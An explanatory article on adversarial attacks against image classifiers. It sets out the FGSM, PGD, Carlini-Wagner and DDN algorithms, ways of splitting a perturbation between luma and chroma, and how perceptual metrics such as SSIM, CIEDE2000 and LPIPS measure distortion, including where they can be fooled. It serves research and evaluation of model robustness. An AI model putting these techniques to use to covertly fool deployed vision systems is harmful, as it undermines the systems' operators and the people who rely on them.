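# Perceptual distance and the trade-off between attack strength and image quality in adversarial examples

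## What is an attack budget, and what is traded for what?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it while a person sees little or no change. The classifier is usually a neural network that takes in pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the thousand categories of ImageNet, a photograph collection used in many experiments in this field. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported the effect in neural networks. The best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is a photograph of a panda that the network labels a gibbon after a change to each colour value about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

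The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and the attack budget is the limit on its size. A bigger budget generally makes the classifier easier to fool but the change easier to see. The budget allocation is how the attacker divides the change, for instance between brightness and colour. Whether brightness is the efficient place for the change, as is commonly claimed, depends a good deal on how one measures attack strength and image quality.

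### What counts as fooling the classifier

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label, $C(x)$ is the label the classifier returns, and $x' = x + \delta$ is the altered image, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds when $C(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack is harder, since it succeeds only when $C(x') = t$ for one chosen wrong label $t$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, pointed out that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can yield uninteresting mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another, so they also targeted the label the network rated least likely. Both kinds of attack also require $x'$ to stay within some distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, because otherwise the attacker could substitute a photograph of something else.

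*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes three definitions of a "wrong" answer on an altered image: the answer differs from the classifier's answer on the original, it is incorrect for what the altered image now shows, or it differs from the original's correct label. These definitions agree when the classifier labeled the original correctly and the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows.

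In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole target network, including its learned weights, and can compute how each pixel affects its output. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and tries it on another. Transfer attacks are usually weaker. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Its accuracy was 46% against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

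### What a bound of 8/255 permits

The usual way to state a budget is to bound an Lp norm of the perturbation. For a perturbation with $n$ entries, one per colour value per pixel,

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

L2 is ordinary Euclidean length. L-infinity is the largest single change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a maximum budget for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change.

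An 8-bit image stores each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most attack code divides these by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A bound of $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 8/255$ therefore lets each value change by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image can change by as much, independently. Values close to 0 or 255 have less room, because the result must still be a valid image.

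Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to argue that small changes to the inputs can have a large effect on the output. If the attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size $m$, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect grows with $n$, which is 268,203 for a 299 × 299 colour photograph, while the largest single change stays at $\varepsilon$.

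The same number makes L2 and L-infinity budgets hard to compare by eye. A perturbation that changes every value in such a photograph by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 16. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) show an example in which a perturbation of L2 length 0.7 makes a network label an image of a retriever as a microwave.

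The L-infinity and L2 norms can also rank the same attacks differently. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, ran several attacks on 1,000 photographs against the Inception v3 network, and two of them succeeded on every image. For the attack that minimises the L-infinity norm, the largest change averaged 1.59 levels and the L2 length averaged 2.51. The attack that minimises the L2 norm, at its most thorough setting, had a higher average largest change, 8.45 levels, but a lower average L2 length, 0.92.

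### Two ways to set the problem

An attacker wants a confident mistake and a small perturbation, but these goals conflict. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack as a problem with two objectives and groups algorithms into two families, depending on which objective becomes the constraint. In the table, $J$ is the loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label.

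| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-distance attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | maximise $J(x+\delta, y)$ | minimise $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ |
| Constraint | $\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$ | $C(x+\delta) \neq y$ |
| Valid image | $x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$ | $x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$ |
| Outcome per image | success or failure at $\varepsilon$ | a distance |

The fixed-budget problem is easier because, if a step takes the perturbation outside the bound, the algorithm can move it back to the nearest allowed point and continue. Rony and colleagues explain that the constraint $C(x+\delta) \neq y$ has no such simple correction because it depends on the network's prediction. A fixed-budget attack can also be used to look for a minimal perturbation, by running it repeatedly on one image with a binary search for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which it succeeds. *AttackBench* (2024) uses a search of this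 kind to compare both families on one scale.

### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which to change each colour value to increase the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$. This takes little computation, but it often uses more of the budget than is needed to cause the mistake.

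Kurakin and his co-authors turned this into the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k,y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x .$$

Clipping keeps each pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of its original and inside the valid range. The attack moved each value by one level per step and ran for the smaller of $\varepsilon+4$ and $1.25\,\varepsilon$ steps, or ten steps for a budget of 8 levels.

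Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, replaces the clip with a general projection $\Pi$ onto the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed images:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k,y))\big).$$

For an L-infinity bound, PGD uses the same clip as BIM for its projection. In practice, it differs from BIM by starting from a random point inside the budget, often with several restarts. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final losses were very similar, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

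Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack belongs to the minimum-distance family. It swaps the awkward constraint for a penalty with weight $c$. In its untargeted form it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(Z(x')_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z(x')_i,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. The penalty falls as some wrong class gains on the correct one, and stops falling once the wrong class leads by $\kappa$, the confidence margin. With $\kappa = 0$ the result lies right at the edge of the mistake, which is fine for a white-box test. Sielmann (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, warns that such barely successful images hardly ever fool a second network, so transfer tests need a larger $\kappa$ and accept a larger perturbation in return. To keep pixel values valid the attack optimises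 a variable $w$ with $x+\delta = \tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$, which cannot leave the range from 0 to 1.

The constant $c$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the image never crosses into a wrong class; if it is too large, the penalty outweighs the distance term and the perturbation is larger than necessary. Rony and colleagues plotted the best value for images of handwritten digits and found that it ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^{5}$. Carlini and Wagner searched for it in 20 rounds of 10,000 optimisation steps.

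The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), which Rony and colleagues proposed as a remedy, drops the penalty. At each step it adds a unit-length gradient step to the perturbation, then rescales the result to a length that depends only on whether the last attempt worked:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + \alpha\frac{\nabla_x J(x_k,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_k,y)\rVert_2}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x + \varepsilon_{k+1}\frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\lVert\delta_{k+1}\rVert_2},$$

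$$\varepsilon_{k+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_k \ \text{ if } x_k \text{ fools the network, otherwise } (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_k .$$

The attack shortens the perturbation after a success, lengthens it after a failure, and returns the shortest one that succeeded. Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in under ten minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's method took more than 35 hours. Cinà and colleagues later compared 102 attacks and listed Rony and colleagues' attack among the few consistently strong performers.

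### Separating brightness from colour

Unlike human eyes, all these formulas treat red, green and blue alike. Zhao and colleagues added random noise of up to 15 levels to the green channel of a solid green patch, and the same noise to the blue channel of another copy. The noise is visible in the first copy but not in the second, although the two perturbations are the same size under every Lp norm.

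To control brightness and colour separately, an attacker can convert the image to YCbCr, the colour space that JPEG compression normally uses. Y is luma, the brightness channel; Cb and Cr are the chroma channels, which record how far the blue and red values depart from it. Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, give the conversion from the JPEG file standard, with all channels running from 0 to 255:

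$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, \qquad C_b = \frac{B - Y}{1.772} + 128, \qquad C_r = \frac{R - Y}{1.402} + 128 .$$

To go back, subtract 128 from each chroma value, so that $u = C_b - 128$ and $v = C_r - 128$. Then

$$B = Y + 1.772\,u, \qquad R = Y + 1.402\,v, \qquad G = Y - 0.344136\,u - 0.714136\,v .$$

The formula for Y fits what happened to the green patch. A shift of 15 levels in green moves luma by 8.8, and the same shift in blue moves it by only 1.7. The inverse equations matter when setting a separate bound for each channel, because eight levels of chroma and eight levels of luma change the image that the classifier receives by different amounts. Raising Y by 8 raises red, green and blue by 8 each, but raising Cb by 8 raises blue by about 14, lowers green by nearly 3 and leaves red unchanged.

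### More success, more distortion

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) write in their survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* that "stronger perturbations typically increase attack success rates but become more visible". The measured relationship is less smooth. Kurakin and colleagues attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with budgets from 2 to 128 levels. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budgets, had little further effect up to 32 levels, and then reduced accuracy almost to zero by 128, when people could not recognise the pictures either. BIM produced better adversarial images below 48 levels but stopped improving after that. The team kept its remaining experiments to 16 levels or fewer, where viewers see at most slight noise.

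A medical-imaging study, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), found that raising the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 barely changed attack success. White-box success against convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%, and transfer success between 75.5% and 79.0%. The study interprets this as a sign that success and perturbation size are largely separate. A simpler explanation for the white-box figures is that success had already nearly levelled off at 2/255, so a larger budget could add little except distortion. That explanation fits the transfer figures less well, because they stayed flat well below 100%.

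A success rate alone is not enough to establish that one allocation is better than another, because the one with the higher rate may have altered the image more. An allocation is better only if it succeeds more often at equal distortion. Sielmann calls this efficiency, meaning success in proportion to perceived distance.

### Reading a success-distance curve

The tool for the comparison is a plot of success rate against measured distance as the budget grows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommended success-against-budget curves as a routine check, and added that with no limit on distortion any attack should reach 100%; one that doesn't is probably faulty. A minimum-distance attack supplies the whole curve in one run. If $d_i$ is the distance it needed for image $i$, then

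$$S(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\,d_i \le d\,]$$

is the share of $M$ images that it fooled within distance $d$. A fixed-budget attack needs a run at each budget, and each run gives one point: the average distance of its images and its success rate.

The attack success rate depends on which images are counted in $M$. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts only images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. If it counted every image, the attack success rate against a classifier with 80% accuracy would be 20% before any image was changed.

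Suppose allocation A spreads the change over all channels and allocation B puts most of it into luma. Someone runs both at three budget settings and measures distance on a perceptual scale, which is meant to track visible difference.

| Budget setting (invented data) | A: distance | A: success | B: distance | B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 30% | 2 | 44% |
| Medium | 2 | 50% | 4 | 76% |
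| Large | 4 | 70% | 8 | 90% |

In every row, B's images are twice as far from the originals as A's, so B's higher success rates don't show that it is the better attack at equal distance. At a distance of 2, A fools the classifier on 50% of images and B on 44%. At a distance of 4, A fools it on 70% and B on 76%. If we draw straight lines between the points, the curves cross at a distance of 3. A is the better choice for someone who needs the change to stay very small, and B for someone who can tolerate more. We can also compare the distances needed for equal success. To reach 70%, A needs a distance of 4 and B about 3.6.

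Crossings also occur in real data, at least between defended networks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of such networks by how well they withstood attack depended heavily on the budget. When they moved the L2 budget away from the customary value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places. They also stress that the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest one that exists, so a poor curve may be the result of an inadequate search. The gap between the two distances can be large. Cinà and colleagues scored one well-known attack at 90.9% of the best achievable result on CIFAR-10 using one software library, and at 26% using another.

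The remaining weak point is the horizontal axis. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses a budget on the sum of all absolute changes and adds a cap on the change to any single value, which forces the attack to spread its perturbation more widely. The attack kept much of its success under the cap. On ImageNet, the selected capped attacks also scored lower on two learned image distances, LPIPS and DISTS, even when the comparison covered only images on which both versions had succeeded. The study claims lower distortion by those two metrics, not that people would fail to notice the change.

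## How do perceptual metrics measure distortion?

LPIPS and DISTS are two of several formulas that reduce a pair of images to one number, which can be plotted on the horizontal axis of a success-distance curve. The formulas often disagree because each leaves out something that another includes. The green patch from Zhao and colleagues, where the same noise is visible in the green channel but not in the blue, is simple enough that most of the formulas can be calculated for it by hand.

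The patch is 20 by 20 pixels, and every pixel has red 15, green 240 and blue 15. With these starting values, noise of up to 15 levels in either direction keeps every value in both noisy copies between 0 and 255. Zhao and colleagues judged the result by eye and ran no observer test, though the comparison is easy to repeat on a screen.

### PSNR is the L2 length on another scale

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to all $n$ colour values, and compares it with the largest value a pixel can take. With values on a scale from 0 to 1,

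$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{n},\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}=10\log_{10}n-20\log_{10}\lVert\delta\rVert_2 .$$

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher score means a smaller change. For a given image, it ranks perturbations exactly as L2 does, and doubling the L2 length always lowers the score by 6 decibels. Changing every value of a 299 × 299 colour photograph by 8 levels gives a PSNR of 30, while a perturbation of L2 length 0.92 gives about 55. PSNR's one practical advantage over L2 is that it divides by $n$, which makes scores comparable across small and large images.

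Both noisy patches have a PSNR of about 34 decibels, so PSNR doesn't capture the difference between them. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, showed the same problem with a photograph of a boat. They altered it in five ways, adjusting each so that the mean squared error was 210 for pixel values from 0 to 255. The slightly brightened version and the badly blurred one therefore have the same PSNR, just under 25 decibels.

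### SSIM compares small neighbourhoods

Wang and colleagues proposed structural similarity (SSIM) as a remedy. Their reasoning was that people look at a picture to make out the structure of objects, so a change that leaves the structure recoverable should cost little. SSIM slides a window of 11 × 11 pixels over both images and gives the central pixels more weight. In each position it computes the mean brightness of the original and the altered image ($\mu$ and $\mu'$), their variances ($\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$) and their covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$, which measures how far the two patterns rise and fall together. Then

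$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu\mu'+C_1}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2}.$$

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure together. The constants $C_1=(0.01\times255)^2\approx6.5$ and $C_2=(0.03\times255)^2\approx58.5$ keep the denominators away from zero when the window is very dark or nearly uniform. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. The brightened boat scored 0.99, the blurred one 0.71 and a heavily JPEG-compressed one 0.69.

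It helps to rewrite the second factor, as Hameed and György (2021) do in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2}=1-\frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance of the perturbation inside the window. So SSIM is still a squared error, only divided by how busy the neighbourhood is. Noise that brings a perfectly flat area down to about 0.7 leaves a textured area, with a standard deviation of 30 levels, at about 0.985. That matches the everyday observation that texture hides noise. It also explains a finding that *Understanding SSIM* (2020) cites against the idea that SSIM models human vision: with the constants set to zero, SSIM tracks a locally computed mean squared error very closely.

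Dividing by local contrast matters in some comparisons. Hameed and György show two altered versions of a handwritten 3 whose L1, L2 and L-infinity distances from the original are almost equal. One is nearly unreadable and scores 0.39, while the other is still clearly a 3 and scores 0.58.

SSIM implementations differ in how they handle colour. Wang and colleagues computed it on brightness alone. They found that adding the other colour components made little difference on their compressed photographs, but warned that this might not hold for colour images in general. Many users follow them and convert images to greyscale first. Hameed and György score red, green and blue separately and take the average. Another variant gives luma a weight of 0.8 and each chroma channel a weight of 0.1.

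For the green patch, SSIM computed on greyscale is about 0.7 for the copy with green noise and about 0.98 for the copy with blue noise, in line with what the eye sees. Averaging SSIM over the three colour channels instead gives about 0.81 for both copies, because two channels are untouched and the third carries the same noise in each case. So two papers that both report "SSIM" can rank the same pair of attacks differently.

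Greyscale SSIM can also miss differences that are easy to see. *Understanding SSIM* presents pairs of solid colours that anyone can tell apart but that score about 0.99, because many different colours share one grey value. It advises against using SSIM on colour images at all. An attack that works only through colour could therefore get a nearly perfect score. The first factor is also extremely sensitive near black. A change from level 0 to level 2, which is hard to see, gives 0.62, while the same change from 253 to 255 gives almost exactly 1.

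### CIELAB treats colour as a position

CIELAB is a colour space in which equal distances are meant to correspond to colour differences that look about equal. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) introduced it in 1976. Its three coordinates are lightness $L^*$, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white; $a^*$, from green to red; and $b^*$, from blue to yellow.

Getting there from an image file takes three steps. An 8-bit colour value is not proportional to the light a screen emits, so the software first undoes that encoding. For the usual encoding, sRGB, a value $v$ between 0 and 1 corresponds to a light intensity of $((v+0.055)/1.055)^{2.4}$, except very near black. Next, a fixed matrix turns the three intensities into the quantities $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, of which $Y$ is luminance, the amount of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity. The last step divides by the values for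 white, $X_n$, $Y_n$ and $Z_n$, and compresses the result:

$$L^*=116\,f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)-16,\quad a^*=500\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{X}{X_n}\right)-f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)\right],\quad b^*=200\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)-f\!\left(\tfrac{Z}{Z_n}\right)\right].$$

Here $f$ is the cube root, with a straight line in place of the steep part near zero: $f(t)=t/(3\delta_0^2)+4/29$ when $t\le\delta_0^3$, with $\delta_0=6/29$. The distance between two colours is then ordinary Euclidean distance,

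$$\Delta E_{ab}=\sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2+(\Delta a^*)^2+(\Delta b^*)^2}.$$

*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Bassett, Graves and Reilly, 2020) uses this distance instead of its more accurate successor because it is much simpler to compute inside an attack.

### CIEDE2000 corrects the map

CIELAB only partly achieved its aim. People are much worse at noticing a change in the strength of a colour when the colour is already strong, and CIELAB distance does not account for that. CIEDE2000, which the CIE published in 2001, keeps the CIELAB coordinates and rescales the differences. This description follows *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula* (Sharma, Wu and Dalal, 2005).

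The formula separates a colour difference into lightness, chroma and hue. "Chroma" here means how far a colour lies from grey, not the Cb and Cr channels of YCbCr. Hue is the angle around the grey axis. The first step stretches $a^*$ for colours close to grey. With $\bar C^*$ the average of $\sqrt{a^{*2}+b^{*2}}$ over the two colours,

$$G=\tfrac12\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{\bar C^{*7}}{\bar C^{*7}+25^7}}\right),\qquad a'=(1+G)\,a^*,\qquad C'=\sqrt{a'^2+b^{*2}},$$

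and $h'$ is the angle of the point $(a',b^*)$ in degrees. The second step takes the three differences:

$$\Delta L'=L^*_2-L^*_1,\qquad \Delta C'=C'_2-C'_1,\qquad \Delta H'=2\sqrt{C'_1C'_2}\,\sin\frac{\Delta h'}{2},$$

with $\Delta h'$ measured the short way round the circle. The third step divides each difference by a weight and combines them:

$$\Delta E_{00}=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2+R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}.$$

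(The full formula also has three constants for unusual viewing conditions, normally all equal to 1.) The weights depend on the average lightness $\bar L$, chroma $\bar C'$ and hue $\bar h'$ of the two colours:

$$S_L=1+\frac{0.015(\bar L-50)^2}{\sqrt{20+(\bar L-50)^2}},\qquad S_C=1+0.045\,\bar C',\qquad S_H=1+0.015\,\bar C'\,T,$$

$$T=1-0.17\cos(\bar h'-30^\circ)+0.24\cos 2\bar h'+0.32\cos(3\bar h'+6^\circ)-0.20\cos(4\bar h'-63^\circ),$$

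$$R_T=-2\sqrt{\frac{\bar C'^7}{\bar C'^7+25^7}}\;\sin\!\left(60^\circ\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{\bar h'-275^\circ}{25^\circ}\right)^2\right]\right).$$

$S_C$ makes the largest correction for saturated colours. It is 1 for grey and about 6 for the green patch, so a chroma difference in the green patch counts for about a sixth of its CIELAB size. $S_L$ reduces the weight of lightness differences in very light and very dark colours. The interaction term $R_T$ is close to zero except near blue, around a hue angle of 275 degrees, where it makes the distance depend on whether chroma and hue change in the same direction or opposite directions.

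The test colours published by Sharma and colleagues show how much CIEDE2000 rescales CIELAB distances. Two colours near grey that are 0.80 apart in CIELAB have a CIEDE2000 difference of 1.00, while two saturated blues have to be 2.06 apart to reach the same value. Sharma and colleagues published the colours because several programs in circulation, some from reputable sources, passed the official worked examples but still computed the formula wrongly. One mistake is to drop the signs of the chroma and hue differences, which affects only the interaction term. For the blue pair, a program with this mistake would return about 0.47 instead of 1.00, so it could roughly halve the measured distortion of an attack that hides its changes in blue regions.

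### Why luma does not fully explain the patch

Luma gives green about five times the weight of blue, which partly explains the green patch. But it applies the same weights to every colour, while the visibility of a change varies a great deal from colour to colour. The table below applies the formulas to the same 15-level increase in the green patch and in a mid-grey one, treating each as a solid sRGB colour.

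| Increase of 15 levels | Luma change | Change in $L^*$ | CIELAB distance | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green patch, green channel | 8.8 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Green patch, blue channel | 1.7 | 0.03 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Mid-grey patch, green channel | 8.8 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| Mid-grey patch, blue channel | 1.7 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 |

On the green patch, luma understates the gap between the green and blue changes because it adds up encoded values, which are not proportional to the light that reaches the eye. As a share of each channel's maximum, raising green from 240 to 255 adds about 16 times as much light as raising blue from 15 to 30. The eye is also more sensitive to green, so the luminance changes differ by a factor of about 155, compared with a factor of 5 in luma.

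The blue change still shifts the colour by 2.2 units in CIELAB, almost all of it in $b^*$. CIEDE2000 reduces this to 0.5 because the patch is so saturated. It makes no such reduction on mid-grey, where the same blue change gives a difference of 7.7 with the same luma change of 1.7 levels. So the blue noise is hard to see partly because it hardly changes the brightness, and partly because a vivid green surrounds it. This fits Zhao and colleagues' report that their own colour-based attacks are not well hidden in smooth areas of low saturation.

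Bassett and colleagues give an example in which luma gets the order wrong. They drew crosses on a pure blue background, each differing from it by a fifth of the full range in one channel. The red change has a CIELAB distance of 3.04 and the green change 17.23. The blue change moves luma least of the three, by 6 levels against 15 for red and 30 for green, and yet its distance is the largest. (The paper prints 76.94 for it, but the conversion formulas give about 22.)

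### From colour differences to one image score

CIEDE2000 compares two colours, so an image needs some rule for combining tens of thousands of differences. Zhao and colleagues take the L2 length of the list:

$$D_{00}(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_{i}\Delta E_{00}(x_i,x'_i)^2},$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels. On their 299 × 299 photographs, the attack that minimises the L-infinity norm scored 318 on average and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, at its most thorough setting, scored 114. These look alarming next to single-colour differences of 0.5 or 3, but there are 89,401 pixels in the sum. Dividing by 299, the square root of that number, gives a typical difference per pixel of about 1.1 for the first attack and 0.4 for the second.

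The score therefore grows with image size. It is roughly 39 for the green noise patch and 5 for the blue, and patches twice as wide with the same noise would score twice as much. Comparing results from papers that use different image sizes requires the per-pixel figure. Even that figure doesn't show how the changes vary across pixels. For example, a typical difference of 0.4 could mean 0.4 at every pixel, or 4 at one pixel in a hundred and none elsewhere.

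In *A new algorithm for calculating perceived colour difference of images*, Hong and Luo tested a simpler rule, the plain average of CIELAB differences, on two edits of a photograph of a woman. One edit shifted every pixel by the same amount, and the other changed only her skin, her blue dress and the decorations. The averages were nearly equal, at 3.75 and 3.72, but all ten observers judged the second edit to be much further from the original. Hong and Luo corrected this by grouping pixels by hue, giving more weight to common hues, and squaring the differences, which changed the scores to 3.60 and 8.98. The L2 rule also squares differences, so it should partly correct the problem. For example, a difference of 15 over a quarter of an image has the same average as a difference of 3.75 everywhere, but twice the L2 score.

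No such pooling rule recovers the spatial information lost in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. If we shuffle the pixels of both images in the same random order, the pooled CIEDE2000 score stays the same. The score therefore does not depend on whether a change is in a clear sky or among leaves, or whether neighbouring pixels changed together as a soft tint or separately as grain. One older remedy, S-CIELAB, blurs both images before comparing them, to imitate the eye's limited resolution. The eye resolves fine colour detail less well than fine brightness detail, which is another reason pixel-sized blue noise tends to be invisible.

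### Which differences are visible?

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual interpretation of CIEDE2000 values. People cannot see a difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and see one at a glance between 2 and 10. Above 10, they see two different colours. The patch is consistent with this scale, since a 15-level step changes the value by about 3 in green, which is visible at a glance, and by at most 0.5 in blue, which is not visible.

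These cut-offs are rules of thumb, and Rony and colleagues cite no experiment for them. They apply to a pair of colours, not to the pooled image score, so a score of 114 does not mean the change is a hundred times the visible limit. Sharma and colleagues also note that the formula is meant for small differences, so large values are less trustworthy.

These formulas are harder to apply to noisy images. According to Hong and Luo, the experiments behind them used uniform patches on a grey background, covering at least 4 degrees of the visual field. On an ordinary desktop monitor 60 centimetres away, 4 degrees is about 160 pixels, whereas adversarial noise can change from one pixel to the next. It is unclear whether this difference makes the thresholds too strict or too loose. Hong and Luo say that the eye is more tolerant of errors in small patches, which would make a limit of 1 too strict.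 But they also report an observation by the colour scientist John McCann that randomly scattered errors look larger than they are, while a uniform shift looks smaller because the eye adapts to it. For whole images, they use a difference of about 4 as the limit of what viewers accept, which is a looser standard than what viewers can see.

A CIE report nevertheless recommends CIELAB or CIEDE2000 for comparing two images side by side, in the same medium and under the same lighting. Using them to rank similar changes to one picture therefore seems reasonable, but the recommendation is much weaker support for calling an attack imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) found that three colour-based attacks were not imperceptible to human viewers.

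### LPIPS, DISTS and TOPIQ compare network features

Learned metrics pass both images through a neural network trained on photographs and compare its internal responses, rather than applying hand-written rules of vision. The network's responses depend on neighbouring pixels, texture and colour.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) takes the responses at several layers. Each layer $l$ produces a grid of $H_l\times W_l$ positions with a list of feature values at each one. LPIPS scales every list to length 1, so that the pattern of features counts and their overall strength does not. It then subtracts the two images' lists, multiplies each feature by a weight, squares, averages over positions and adds up the layers:

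$$d(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat o^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\hat o^{\,l}_{hw}(x')\right)\right\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\hat o^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the scaled list at one position, $w_l$ holds the weights for layer $l$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Identical images score 0. The weights come from human judgments about which of two distorted images is closer to an original (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023, *R-LPIPS*). Of the three networks tested for LPIPS, SqueezeNet, AlexNet and VGG, AlexNet worked best. Each network has its own scale, so an LPIPS of 0.1 from AlexNet is a different amount of distortion from 0.1 from VGG.

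Image size also affects LPIPS, even though the formula averages over positions. A network's filters cover a fixed number of pixels, so enlarging both images changes the input to each filter. The same noise becomes coarser, and each object covers more positions in the grid. In AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, the grid has 17 × 17 positions for a 299 × 299 photograph but only one for a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. LPIPS values are comparable only when the network, its weights and the image size all match.

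A more basic difficulty is that LPIPS relies on a neural network, which small perturbations can fool. Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for perturbations of at most 0.05, about 13 levels, that would raise LPIPS as much as possible. On nearly every image in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they got it above 0.5, a value that earlier work had treated as visible to people. They then retrained the metric's weights on adversarial examples, and the new metric gave the same images low scores. They describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but a change of 13 levels may be more visible than that, and the low scores could also mean that the retrained metric is less sensitive. Still, a perturbation designed to disturb one image classifier may well disturb the features of another. LPIPS could then be large because the attack works rather than because the change is visible.

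DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) applies the idea of SSIM to network features. For each feature map, it compares texture using the two images' means and structure using the covariance between the images. Both comparisons are fractions of the same form as those in SSIM, and DISTS is 1 minus their weighted sum, with learned weights. A mean over the whole map ignores position, so DISTS is fairly tolerant when one patch of grass replaces another. An attacker might therefore be able to perturb textured regions while increasing DISTS only slightly.

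TOPIQ uses a neural network that first recognises what an image contains and then weights local distortions accordingly, so damage to a face can count for more than damage to the background. The network is trained on human quality ratings, and a higher score means better quality. One version compares an image with its original and so measures a distance between them, while another rates the image alone.

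## Which metrics agree with human observers?

On average, LPIPS matches human judgments of how visible an attack is better than the other common metrics do. But for a single image or a new kind of alteration, no metric tested against human judgments can reliably replace them. Which metrics match best also depends on the task, because people comparing two images side by side notice different things from people deciding whether a single image is genuine.

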